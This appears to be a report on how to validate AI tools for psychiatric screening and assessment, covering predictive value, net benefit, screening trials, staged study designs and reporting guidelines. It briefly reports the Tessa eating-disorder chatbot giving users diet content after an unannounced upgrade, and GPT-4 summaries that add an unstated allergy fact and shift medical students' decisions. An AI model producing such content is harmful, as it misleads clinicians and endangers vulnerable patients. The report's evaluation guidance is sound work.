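A tool's scores can correlate equally well with interviews in two groups and still be too low in one of them. Suppose the correlation is 0.80 among both younger and older patients, but older patients score 6 points lower at the same level of depression, perhaps because they write more briefly. A cut-off of 60 then works like a cut-off of 66 for older patients, and the clinic will miss more of those who are depressed. To detect this difference, researchers have to compare the scores of people from different groups whom an interviewer has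 judged equally depressed.

A tool may not need a full new study in every clinic, although some critics doubt that validation is worthwhile because results from one clinic may not transfer to another. The testing standards ask for evidence for each new use, but the amount can vary. If a tool has worked in several countries and with several kinds of patients, a clinic like the ones already studied may need only a modest check of its own. A clinic that serves people whom no study has included needs much more evidence.

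## Whether a valid assessment improves decisions and care

Suppose a clinic has checked a depression screen against diagnostic interviews with its own patients and found that its sensitivity and specificity were both 85%. Those are respectable figures, and they match the PHQ-9 results from a meta-analysis cited in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025). But the clinic still doesn't know whether its patients would be better off with the screen, because that also depends on how common depression is among them and on what the doctors do after a positive result.

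### What a positive result means

If 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are depressed, the screen sorts them like this:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 flagged patients are depressed, a positive predictive value of 39%. The value is low because patients without depression outnumber those with it nine to one, so wrongly flagging 15% of the first group produces more flags than correctly flagging 85% of the second.

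If an employer offers the same screen to 1,000 staff, of whom 10 are depressed, it will flag 8 or 9 of those 10 and about 149 of the other 990, so only about 5% of flagged staff are depressed. In a study where half the participants were depressed, 85% of those flagged would be depressed. A developer can therefore report a high predictive value just by recruiting many ill people, and a buyer has to recalculate it for the setting where the tool will be used.

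Suicide attempts are rarer still. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has a model that estimates suicide risk from health records, including past diagnoses and medications. *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide* (2022), a trial registry entry, reports that the model's number needed to screen, which is how many people doctors would have to screen to find one case, is 271 for suicide attempts and 23 for suicidal thoughts. About 4% of those screened would therefore have suicidal thoughts, and fewer than 0.4% would attempt suicide. That may be good enough if the doctor only asks a few questions, but it would be a very poor basis for admitting people to hospital.

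### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Net benefit puts a tool's correct flags and false alarms on one scale, taking into account what the doctor will do with a flag:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of people tested and p the risk at which the doctor would act. For example, a doctor who offers a diagnostic interview to anyone with at least a 20% chance of being depressed accepts four unnecessary interviews for each depressed patient found. The harm of one false positive is therefore a quarter (0.2/0.8) of the benefit of one true positive.

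Suppose the clinic already uses a questionnaire that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With 100 depressed patients in 1,000 and p = 0.2, the two compare as follows:

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 85 | 135 | 0.085 − 0.135 × 0.25 = 0.051 |
| Existing questionnaire | 80 | 90 | 0.080 − 0.090 × 0.25 = 0.058 |

The new tool is more sensitive but is the worse choice here. It finds five more depressed patients but also raises 45 more false alarms. If four false alarms count as much as one found case, those 45 cancel out about 11 found cases, which is more than the five gained. Both options are better than interviewing nobody, which scores 0, or interviewing everybody, which scores −0.125.

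The ranking can reverse with a different p. If missing a case is so serious that the doctor would act on a 5% risk, the new tool scores 0.078 and the questionnaire 0.075. They score the same at 10%. The clinic therefore has to decide how many unnecessary interviews it will accept before it can say which instrument is better, and it can't get that number from an accuracy study. Among the employer's staff, the new tool scores −0.029 at p = 0.2, so it would be better not to screen them.

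### Whether assessed patients fare better

Net benefit counts each depressed patient found as a gain, but finding a patient helps them only if something useful follows. Hayes, Nelson and Jarrett (1987) named this benefit "treatment utility" in *The Treatment Utility of Assessment*. An assessment has treatment utility if people assessed with it do better in treatment than similar people assessed without it.

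*When and How Assessment Matters*, a review by Kamphuis, Noordhof and Hopwood (2021), finds mixed results on whether assessment improves care, and few well-designed studies. It describes a 1992 experiment in which 90 people with a specific phobia received one of three treatments. One group got a standard treatment based on gradually facing the feared object. Therapists tailored the second group's treatment to an individual analysis of each patient's behaviour, and based the third group's treatment on an analysis of another patient. The standard treatment worked best, and patients treated according to their own analysis did no better than those treated according to someone else's.

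This experiment applies the mismatched-pair baseline to recovery instead of text, and is a much harder test to pass. An individual report could describe a patient accurately and still fail it. Kamphuis and colleagues argue that assessment was unlikely to show a benefit here, because phobias are well understood and the standard treatment is very effective, so tailoring mostly meant departing from what works. Their objection is fair, and it also means a developer should not expect a detailed personal report to help where one treatment suits nearly everyone.

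Other null results are harder to dismiss. In a 2005 study at a university clinic, patients whose therapists saw their results on the MMPI-2 personality questionnaire did no better on symptoms, attendance or drop-out than patients whose therapists did not. A 2018 Swedish study compared extended psychological assessment with a standard intake interview for 227 women in compulsory care for addiction and other disorders, and found no benefit over five years. Kamphuis and colleagues point out that the therapists in the first study may not have used the results, and that little is known about which patients need which treatment. Assessment also cannot improve a choice between treatments that work about equally well.

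A 2010 meta-analysis of 17 studies found benefits when clinicians worked through assessment results with the patient. The effect was large on the process of therapy (1.11 standard deviations) and smaller on its outcome (0.37). But patients in such studies also get attention and a chance to talk about themselves, which could help even if the test results were wrong. A warm, encouraging report on someone's drawing might make them feel better for the same reason, so a report's benefit to people isn't evidence that it is accurate.

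Kamphuis and colleagues know of no published study showing that structured diagnostic interviews lead to better treatment outcomes than unstructured ones. Perfect agreement with structured interviews would therefore not show that an AI tool improves treatment outcomes.

### Trials of depression screening

Many AI tools are designed to predict PHQ-9 scores, so the effects of PHQ-9 screening are a useful guide to what to expect from AI screening. If telling people their PHQ-9 result does not help them, a tool that reproduces that result is unlikely to do better just because it works from text.

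In the German trial DISCOVER, researchers screened 4,878 people online with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The 1,178 people who scored 10 or more and had no existing diagnosis of depression were randomly assigned to three groups. One group got no feedback, another got its result with general information and advice to see a professional, and the third got feedback tailored to each person's symptoms and circumstances. *The efficacy of feedback after depression screening* (2024), the final report from the German Research Foundation (DFG), gives the results after six months. PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with general feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback. The differences were not significant, and people who got feedback were no more likely to seek help or start treatment.

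The GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial tested whether feedback on depression screening helps when the doctor also receives it, since patients might ignore a message on a screen alone. Patients in 64 German general practices filled in the PHQ-9 in the waiting room. Researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 who screened positive to one of three groups, in which the result went to nobody, to the doctor only, or to both doctor and patient. Results were delivered in sealed envelopes before the consultation. Six months later, scores had fallen by 4.2, 4.2 and 4.9 points respectively, again without a significant difference. The data are compatible with a benefit of up to 1.6 points from informing both, which would still be small.

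In both trials, people improved considerably without feedback. Many people screen positive during a bad spell and then recover, so a developer who measured users only before and after they used the tool could have credited it with an improvement of several points.

The psychiatrist Peter Roy-Byrne, commenting on the general-practice trial, points out that screening can help only if patients who screen positive get effective treatment. That depends on doctors' skills and time and on access to specialists. A more accurate tool would not change any of these, though it could waste less of the doctors' time. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Feedback was probably not cost-effective for patients as a whole, but it looked more promising among those whose depression a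 later interview confirmed. The researchers describe this comparison, which they did not plan in advance, as exploratory.

Repeated measurement during treatment might be more useful than a single screen because it can show that a treatment isn't working. Kamphuis and colleagues describe a successful method in which therapists compare each patient's weekly progress with the usual course of recovery and get a warning when someone falls behind. But *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* (2024), a trial in 141 group practices, found that monitoring patients and giving them feedback did not improve depression after 12 weeks. The researchers could not rule out a worthwhile benefit at 26 weeks. They suggest testing automated monitoring with more instructive feedback, which an AI tool might be well suited to provide.

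*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, planned in internet therapy, but contains no results. A machine-learning tool will predict which patients with depression or anxiety are at risk of not improving, so that therapists can adjust their treatment. This use of AI assessment is promising because each prediction leads to a specific decision while the therapist can still change the treatment.

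### What doctors and patients do with a score

A model's effect can depend heavily on how doctors see its output. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes a trial of the hospital's suicide-risk model in neurology clinics. When the model flagged a patient as at risk, either a pop-up interrupted the doctor or the same information appeared in the patient's chart without an interruption. HealthDay's *Interruptive clinical decision support prompts more suicide risk assessments* (2025) reports that, among 561 patients, doctors decided to screen for suicide risk in 42% of cases with the pop-up and 4% without it.

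The effect on clinical decisions was large and was not due to the model's accuracy. The clinic's screen correctly flags 85 depressed patients. If its doctors followed up flags at the same rates, they would reach about 36 of these patients when the flags appeared as pop-ups, but only 3 or 4 when they appeared as notes in the chart. A validation study would report a sensitivity of 85% in both cases.

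The Vanderbilt trial's main outcome was whether doctors decided to screen, so it does not show that the model prevents suicide attempts. Both groups had the model, so the trial also can't show how doctors would have done without it. Doctors who see many false alarms may start closing the pop-ups unread.

False alarms also take time. If each flagged patient needs a 30-minute interview, interviewing the clinic's 220 flagged patients would take 110 hours, with about 68 of those hours spent on people who are not depressed. With the existing questionnaire, the interviews would take 85 hours in total.

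Relying too much on a tool causes a different problem. Suppose the clinic's doctors would recognise 60% of depressed patients unaided, including 9 of the 15 whom the tool misses. If the doctors feel reassured when the tool doesn't flag a patient and stop asking about depression, those 9 patients miss a diagnosis they would have received without the tool. Arnaout and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the things evaluators should check in tools that summarise information, and this example suggests that assessment tools need the same check.

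Critics of screening worry that a positive result labels healthy people as ill and leads to unnecessary treatment. Sikorski and colleagues looked for these harms among 948 DISCOVER participants. In each group, between 3.5% and 4.9% had received a diagnosis of depression even though an interview at the start had found that they did not meet the criteria. Feedback increased neither this rate nor the rate of unneeded treatment. That is reassuring, but feedback also did not lead more people to seek help, so it had little opportunity to cause misdiagnosis. A tool that did send more people to doctors could cause more harm of this kind.

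Sikorski and colleagues found one possible harm. After a month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got general feedback, 8.1% of those who got tailored feedback and 6.4% of those who got none. The difference between general feedback and none was statistically significant, but it was the only significant one among 16 comparisons and had faded by six months, so it may be due to chance. It still deserves attention, especially because the feedback had no measurable benefit.

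### When a summary changes the decision

A summary can affect care without giving a diagnosis or a score, because doctors base decisions on what it includes. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 written medical cases. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation about each case, then summarised the patient's answers. Medical students read only one version of any case: the original, the conversation or the summary. They decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test, referral or other resource.

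They recommended managing at home over 30% more often with summaries than with the original cases, and allocated resources about 20% less often. They also agreed less with one another when using summaries.

One published example suggests how this could happen. The original describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash and includes physical examination findings. The summary omits his age and presents the remaining examination findings as things the patient reported. It also states that he has no known allergies, which the original does not mention. The summary reads well, and a doctor who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect an error.

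Similarity scores explained little of the change in decisions. The cosine similarity between summary and original correlated at 0.15 with recommending home management and −0.22 with recommending a visit, which accounts for about 2% and 5% of the variation. Readers of summaries closer to the original were also slightly more likely to keep patients at home, although closer summaries should have led to decisions more like those based on the original if similarity were a reliable safeguard.

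Gourabathina and colleagues suspect that summaries with high scores may still obscure clinically important details. The same correlation would also appear if mild, simple cases were both easier to summarise closely and more suitable for care at home. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to correlate similarity with the *change* in decision from original to summary, rather than with the decision itself.

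A developer who used language models in place of doctors might also have missed the problem and concluded that the summaries were harmless. The researchers put the same questions to four language models, whose overall recommendations barely changed between originals and summaries. The majority of models agreed with the majority of students about managing at home for 90% of the original cases but only 64% of the summaries.

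The study is limited because its readers were students, its cases were not psychiatric, and it used GPT-4, which is long out of date. Some of the missing information was lost in the simulated conversation before GPT-4 wrote the summary. The researchers also did not establish which decisions were right, so some of the extra home care may have been appropriate. Still, the study is direct evidence that a summary can change what readers decide. This could happen at least as easily with psychiatric notes, because so much depends on how the writer describes a patient's distress.

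### Tools that save time or improve access

A tool can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a clinician. Where people wait months for an assessment, an equally good one available this week could help them a lot. Null results from screening trials don't rule this out, because those trials tested whether extra information helps, not whether a cheaper or faster assessment can replace a slow one.

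*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative* describes an attempt to shorten a hospital's waiting list for psychiatric evaluation. The 101 participants completed an online module, and an AI system recommended how intensive their care should be and which online therapy programme they should follow. The wait for care fell by 71%, and participants received psychological care within three weeks. The AI and a psychiatrist who saw the same information recommended the same plan for 71% of participants.

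The shorter wait is a real gain for people who would otherwise have waited much longer. It is less clear how much of that gain came from the AI, because the hospital introduced online therapy as part of the same initiative, and a nurse with a checklist might have sent people to it just as quickly. The level of agreement also implies that the AI and the psychiatrist differed on about 29 people. The harm is small if the AI mostly recommended slightly more care than necessary, but the shorter wait would not make up for sending several people at high risk to an online course.

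The tool can also save less time than it first appears to. Among participants whom the AI assigned to less intensive care, 37% later needed a psychiatric consultation. Suppose a psychiatrist normally spends an hour assessing each of 100 such patients, but with the tool spends 15 minutes checking each recommendation. That would save 75 hours, but if 37 patients later need the full hour anyway, the saving falls to 38 hours.

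Anyone who defends a tool on these grounds has to show that any loss of accuracy compared with current practice stays within a margin set in advance, both on average and for the most severe cases. They must also measure the time saved after subtracting the time staff spend checking and correcting the output, and show that patients get treatment sooner. A low price isn't enough. In the general-practice trial, feedback cost little more than a printed sheet or two per patient, but Kreis and colleagues found that it was probably not cost-effective, because most of the cost of care comes after the screen.

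## Study designs needed before use in assessment

It makes sense to run the quickest and safest studies first and to stop when a tool fails one. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a tool gives the same text the same score twice, while a randomised trial takes years and exposes patients to any faults in the tool.

The table lists seven stages for the clinic's depression screen, which turns a written answer into a score from 0 to 100 and flags patients who score 60 or more.

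| Stage | Question | Participants | Comparator | Main measure | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Which decision should the score change, and for whom? | Doctors and patients who would use it | Current practice | A written claim and a frozen version | Nobody can name the decision, or the supplier can't keep the version fixed |
| 2. Laboratory | Does the output depend on the patient, and is it stable? | Stored cases and simulated patients | Wrong, generic and mismatched reports | Response to known changes | Generic reports do as well as real ones, or reruns change more than 5% of flags |
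| 3. Accuracy | Does it find depression in the patients it is for? | Consecutive new patients | PHQ-9, with a blinded interview as reference standard | Sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity may well be under 80%, or the PHQ-9 has a higher net benefit |
| 4. Transfer | Does the accuracy hold elsewhere? | New sites, languages and subgroups | Results from the first clinic | Accuracy in each group | A group falls below the minimum (exclude it until this is fixed) |
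| 5. Silent running | Does it work on an ordinary day? | All new patients for some weeks | Accuracy study and staff capacity | Usable scores and flags per week | Flags exceed the interviews available |
| 6. Randomised trial | Are patients better off? | Clinics, assigned at random | Usual care, including the PHQ-9 | Symptoms after six months | There is no worthwhile benefit, or doctors miss more severe cases |
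| 7. Monitoring | Does it still work? | Current patients and stored cases | Earlier results | Changes in flags and errors | A new version does worse, or serious harm occurs |

The limits in the last column are examples. A clinic should choose its own and write them down before anyone sees the results, because a team that has worked on a tool for two years can find almost any result acceptable.

### Stating the use and freezing the version

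The developer of a screening tool might claim that doctors in adult clinics can use its score to decide which new patients get a diagnostic interview. The developer should also state which uses the claim excludes, such as judging suicide risk or assessing anyone under 18, because the later studies won't test them.

The developer then freezes everything that can change a score, including the model, the prompt, the settings and the cut-off. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, by Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues, describes what went wrong with Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders that originally followed fixed rules. Someone upgraded it to use generative AI, allegedly without the researchers' knowledge, and it started giving users diet content. Any safety testing of the rule-based version no longer showed what users would see.

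*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems that researchers should report. They include the model's name and version, how the researchers chose the prompts, and the date on which they ran a closed model. Researchers also have to explain how their metric, such as cosine similarity, relates to the tool's eventual task and, where applicable, how well it correlates with human evaluation.

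### Laboratory checks

Before researchers score a tool, they should test their scoring method on wrong, generic and mismatched reports. If they reverse the statement about suicidal thoughts in 100 expert reports and a model judge passes 30 of them, nobody should use that judge to approve a tool.

Studies need to run the tool repeatedly on the same input. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that a language model can give different outputs for the same input because it picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones. Suppose a tool flags patients who score 60 or more, and one patient's scores average 58 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4. A single run will flag this patient about 31% of the time. If the tool averages five runs, the figure falls to about 13%. These tests should use patients near the cut-off, since a patient who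 averages 20 will never be flagged.

Researchers can also edit an answer in ways that should have a known effect on the score. Fixing the spelling should not change the score, and adding "I can't get out of bed" should raise it.

Made-up cases are useful for testing difficult diagnoses. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) contains 24,750 of them, built from a psychiatrist-validated map of the diagnostic rules for 23 disorders. Some leave out the fact that would separate two similar disorders, so the correct answer is that both remain possible. Models did well on tidy clinical descriptions and much worse when similar evidence came in fragments, in a patient's own words. A developer who tests only on tidy descriptions will probably overestimate how well the tool would do with real patients.

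### What simulated patients can establish

A stored transcript can't show whether a tool asks good questions, because someone else asked the questions in it. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated patients in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*. In their system, one AI agent interviews the patient in Persian for at most 16 exchanges. Another reads the transcript and lists up to three possible diagnoses, or none if the evidence is too weak.

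The researchers built each simulated patient from a real health record with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. A language model plays the patient using a list of facts, each marked with how readily the patient should reveal it. The patient volunteers some facts, mentions some when the subject comes up, reveals others only when asked directly, and at first holds back the most sensitive. Because the researchers have the full list, they can check what an interviewer missed. They can also interview the same patient twenty times or rehearse a suicidal crisis without putting anyone at risk.

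The system tested by Mohammadi and colleagues ranked the correct diagnosis first for 83% of the 53 patients used during development. They then froze the system and tested it on 81 new simulated patients, and it ranked the correct diagnosis first for 60.5%. A simple prompt without the system's extra tools reached 51.9%. Without the test on new patients, the main reported result would have been the 83% from development.

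The fall may have occurred because the development cases were easier, rather than because the researchers had tuned the system too closely to them. Most of the development patients had mood, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorders, and the system's list included the correct diagnosis for 40 of those 44 patients, but for only 5 of the 9 with other disorders. In the frozen test, 44 of the 81 patients had other disorders. Applying the development rates to that mix predicts that the list would include the correct diagnosis for 72% of patients, close to the actual 70%. This suggests that the difference in case mix explains the fall, although the rate for other disorders is based on only nine patients. A clinic that sees the full range of disorders should expect a result closer to the frozen-test figure.

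Simulated patients may also be easier to diagnose than real ones. When psychology experts interviewed 30 of them, their first diagnosis exactly matched the intended one 29 times. Clinicians who separately interview the same real patient agree much less often. One reason may be that the model that wrote the patients' life stories was given the diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left clues. In the main tests, the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also played the patient, the interviewer and the diagnostician, so it may have interpreted its own questions and answers unusually well.

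Simulated patients are more useful for ruling tools out than for approving them. A tool that misses a simulated patient's clear statement of a suicide plan isn't ready for real patients, but one that notices it may still miss the hints a frightened teenager gives.

Mohammadi and colleagues also had 101 adult volunteers in Iran talk to either the full system's interviewer or a simply prompted one. Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. The full system's answer matched theirs for 39 of 49 people (80%), and the simply prompted version's for 34 of 52 (65%). However, the psychologists proposed no diagnosis for 29 of the 49, so a program that never diagnosed anyone would have matched them 59% of the time in this group.

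The psychologists also had only the information the AI had asked for. If it never asked about past periods of unusual energy, both they and the AI might settle on depression in someone with bipolar disorder, which would count as agreement in the study. This concern is realistic because the psychologists rated the full system's interviewer higher than the simple one for rapport but slightly lower for diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that the study does not establish readiness for clinical use, even under supervision.

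The researchers excluded 12 of the 113 people whose interviews had finished or been stopped for safety, under rules set in advance. Four of the 12 had their interviews stopped early for safety. Leaving such people out is reasonable in a feasibility study, but an accuracy study has to include them, because mistakes about them could do the most harm.

### Accuracy in consecutive patients

The accuracy study enrols the patients the tool is meant for, taking every new adult patient who agrees to take part, in order of arrival. The developer fixes the cut-off beforehand. Each patient writes an answer for the screening tool and fills in the PHQ-9, then within a few days has a structured diagnostic interview with an assessor who has seen neither result.

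The number of patients depends on how precisely the clinic wants to know the sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the number of people with depression should be

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.85 and d = 0.05, the required number of people with depression is 3.84 × 0.1275/0.0025, or about 196. If 10% of new patients are depressed, the clinic has to recruit about 1,960 people to find them. A margin of 10 points would require 49 people with depression and 490 recruits. For the employer in the earlier example, where 1% of staff were depressed, a margin of 5 points would require 19,600 recruits.

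Even 196 people with depression may be too few if the study must show that sensitivity is at least 80% across the whole confidence interval. If the screen detects 85% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 90%, which barely meets that requirement. A screen whose true sensitivity is 85% will score below 85% about half the time by chance and fail. To give such a screen an 80% chance of passing, the study needs about 470 people with depression, which means recruiting about 4,700 people.

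Showing that the screen beats the PHQ-9 is also hard. Suppose that, of the 196 people, the screen alone catches 25 and the PHQ-9 alone catches 15. The screen's advantage is 10 people, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11 points. That advantage could be due to chance, so a clinic that already has the PHQ-9 would have little reason to adopt the screen.

Nearly 2,000 structured interviews are expensive. Researchers can save money by interviewing everyone whom either instrument flags and a random sample of the rest, then giving more weight to the people in the sample. They can't leave out the rest altogether. Among the clinic's 1,000 patients, 15 of the 100 with depression went unflagged. If researchers interviewed only the flagged patients, they would find the other 85 and report a sensitivity of 100% instead of 85%.

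### Biases that make a tool look accurate

Choosing clear cases is perhaps the easiest way to inflate accuracy. Suppose a screen catches 95% of severely depressed people and 75% of mildly depressed ones. If 30% of a clinic's depressed patients are severe cases, the screen will catch 81% of depressed patients overall. In a study that recruits mostly from a psychiatric ward, where 90% of the depressed participants are severe cases, the same screen will catch 93%. Comparing ward patients with healthy students would also inflate specificity, because the students have none of the grief, anxiety or physical illness that causes false alarms in a clinic.

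A reference standard also becomes unreliable if the assessors have seen the tool's output. The clinic's screen wrongly flagged 135 patients. Suppose the assessors diagnose depression in 45 of them because they saw the flag. Those 45 now count as correct flags, so sensitivity rises from 85% to 90% and specificity from 85% to 89%, although the screen hasn't changed.

Choosing the prompt or cut-off after seeing the results also inflates measured accuracy. For example, five prompts might each have a true sensitivity of 85% and be tested on 40 depressed patients. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 91% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because all the prompts are applied to the same answers and their errors would overlap. Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the prompt and cut-off on one set of patients and reporting accuracy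 on another.

Testing a language model carries the added risk that the test cases were in its training data. A model trained on a published case and its diagnosis can simply reproduce that diagnosis. Gallifant and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop and test a model. Testing with newly recruited patients avoids the problem because their answers have never been online.

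*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers most of these points. It adds or modifies 18 items in the general 2015 checklist for accuracy studies. Researchers have to report whether they enrolled patients consecutively, whether they set the cut-offs in advance, and whether the assessors knew the tool's results. But a fully reported study can still be poor, and some researchers don't report everything. One study of sound recordings published its completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, with no entry for how the researchers had chosen the sample size or whether they had checked for algorithmic bias.

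Readers can judge the quality of a study with QUADAS-3, released in February 2026. The University of Bristol explains that reviewers first describe the ideal accuracy trial for their question. They then assess the risk of bias in each estimate rather than in the study as a whole, which *Quadas-3* (2026) lists among the main changes from the previous version. Assessing each estimate suits AI studies well, because one paper may report a sound sensitivity at a cut-off fixed beforehand and a much less reliable one at the cut-off that worked best.

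### New sites, languages and subgroups

If the screen passes in one clinic, the developer repeats the study elsewhere without changing anything. Publicly registering the frozen model beforehand, as Gu and colleagues did with their language models for depression, makes it harder to adjust the screen without disclosing it if the first results are disappointing.

A study large enough to measure a tool's sensitivity overall may be too small to measure it in subgroups. A study with 196 depressed patients might include only 20 who are over 75, and the margin of error for the tool's sensitivity in that group would be about 16 percentage points either way. Even a good result would be weak evidence that the tool works for them. To estimate sensitivity in people over 75 to within 5 points, the study needs 196 depressed patients of that age, so researchers have to recruit extra patients from the groups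 they are most worried about.

The screen also needs a separate accuracy study for each new language. Machine translation of the answers into English before scoring can introduce errors, such as turning an idiom for despair into a complaint about the stomach. If the screen works in English but not in Turkish, the clinic can still use it for English speakers, provided that Turkish speakers are assessed at least as well as they are now.

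### Silent running and early live use

In a silent run, the software scores every new patient but staff don't see the results. This shows how the software handles patients who leave the text box empty, paste in a letter or write in two languages. It also shows how many diagnostic interviews the clinic would need to provide. If the clinic sees 50 new patients a week and the software flags 22% of them, 11 will need an interview. A clinic that can provide only six a week should know this before patients start waiting.

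A patient may write about suicide during the silent run, and it would be wrong to leave that unread for the sake of the study. The clinic should keep asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts, and a staff member should read all the answers the same day, regardless of the screen's result.

After the silent run, a few doctors can start using the scores. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item guideline for small studies in which the tool's advice affects real care. It emphasises safety, changes of version and human factors, such as whether doctors understand the output and how it affects their work. Such a study might reveal that doctors misread a score of 62 as a 62% chance of depression. The experts who developed the guideline dropped two proposed items on health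 economics because they considered it a separate matter, so a clinic that cares about cost has to plan for that itself.

### The randomised comparison

A trial of an AI depression screen should compare care that includes the screen with the care patients would otherwise get, including the PHQ-9 if the clinic uses it. Randomising whole clinics is usually safer than randomising patients, because a doctor who gets scores for half of their patients may start asking all of them about depression.

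Researchers have to follow the same kind of patients in both groups. If they follow flagged patients in one group and patients whom doctors noticed unaided in the other, they will be comparing different kinds of patients. One solution is to run the screen in every clinic, show doctors the results in only half of them, and follow the flagged patients in both groups.

A worthwhile benefit might be 1.5 points on the PHQ-9 after six months. If scores have a standard deviation of 6, the number of depressed patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, is

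n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 1.5² ≈ 251

Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so randomising clinics requires more patients than randomising individuals. If each clinic contributes 20 depressed patients and 5% of the variation in scores is between clinics, the number needed nearly doubles, to 489 patients from about 25 clinics in each group. The total is nearly 1,000 depressed patients, about as many as the German general-practice trial of PHQ-9 feedback enrolled.

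In 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* added 14 items for AI trials, known as CONSORT-AI, to the 2010 version of the general CONSORT checklist. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced that version with a list of 30 items, so researchers now need to consult both CONSORT-AI and the 2025 list.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical one reported 90% of the items in the CONSORT-AI guideline, although only 10 explicitly mentioned using it. However, researchers often left out some items, including the version of the algorithm. Without the version, a clinic can't tell whether the product on sale is the one that worked in the trial.

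### Monitoring and new versions

Once doctors use the screen, the cases it misses become harder to detect, because the clinic mostly interviews flagged patients. The clinic can also interview a random sample of unflagged patients, but only about 2 in 100 of them are depressed if the screen's sensitivity is 85%, and about 4 in 100 if it falls to 70%. A clinic that interviewed 100 unflagged patients every quarter could easily mistake this serious decline for chance.

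A bank of stored cases is more informative when the model changes. If patients in the accuracy study agree to let the developer keep their answers and interview results, a new version can score all 1,960 answers in an hour. If the old version caught 167 of the 196 depressed patients and the new one catches 137, the clinic should refuse the update. The developer has to keep the bank private so that later models aren't trained on it, and add new patients now and then as the clinic's population and people's language change.

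This works for a tool that scores a finished text, but not for one that interviews patients, because a new version will ask different questions and the stored answers won't fit them. Developers of interviewing tools can rerun their tests with simulated patients as a quick check, but a substantial change also calls for a new study with real patients.

### A tool that writes reports from drawings

The same sequence applies to the House-Tree-Person systems. The developer has to begin by naming a decision. Suppose a university counselling service wants to use the reports to decide which students to see first. (If counsellors only want something to talk about, they can use the drawing itself, and a report full of claims about the student is a liability.)

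The next step is to split a typical report into separate claims and ask what could prove each one false:

| Claim | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| The drawn person has no fingers | Looking at the drawing |
| The student feels lonely | A loneliness questionnaire the tool hasn't seen |
| The student puts off starting work | Dated drafts, or a flatmate's account |
| The student's father was distant | Separate interviews with the student and a sibling |
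| The student seeks balance between inner and outer worlds | Nothing |

The developer should delete claims like the last one, about the father, to make the report shorter and much more useful. That claim is barely testable, since siblings may remember the same parent differently, and it doesn't help decide who should be seen first.

Laboratory checks of a tool that interprets drawings are inexpensive. Researchers can give the tool a blank page and see whether it still describes a personality. They can add fingers to a drawing and see which of the tool's claims change. They can ask a trained artist to redraw a student's picture with the same contents. If the tool rates the person who drew the picture as healthier in the redrawn version, it is probably responding to artistic skill.

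A matching test then shows whether the reports contain information specific to each student. Researchers remove every description of the picture from the reports, then give each student two reports, one based on the student's own drawing and one on someone else's. The student picks the one that fits better. Vague flattery doesn't raise the tool's score, because both reports contain it. Students who guess will be right about 50% of the time, and a study with about 200 students has a good chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. If students can't pick out their own reports more often than chance, there is little reason to continue.

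An accuracy study should compare the drawing tool's claims with questionnaires and blinded interviews in consecutive students who come to the service. Researchers should name one or two main claims in advance, because if twelve independent claims are all worthless, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 46% chance that at least one looks significant. They should also compare the tool with a direct question, such as "Do you often feel lonely?", which takes ten seconds. If the tool adds nothing to the answer, evaluation should stop there, without a trial.

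### What the American regulator requires

In the United States, software intended to diagnose a psychiatric condition can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records outside advisers' views on such devices when they use generative AI. Their main example was a prescription chatbot for treating depression. They wanted study participants who resemble real patients, analyses that account for missed cases, and a better comparator than a waiting list.

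The committee then considered a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician. Members thought trials might have to show that it performs as well as a device with human involvement. They also wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. This advice to the agency does not bind developers.

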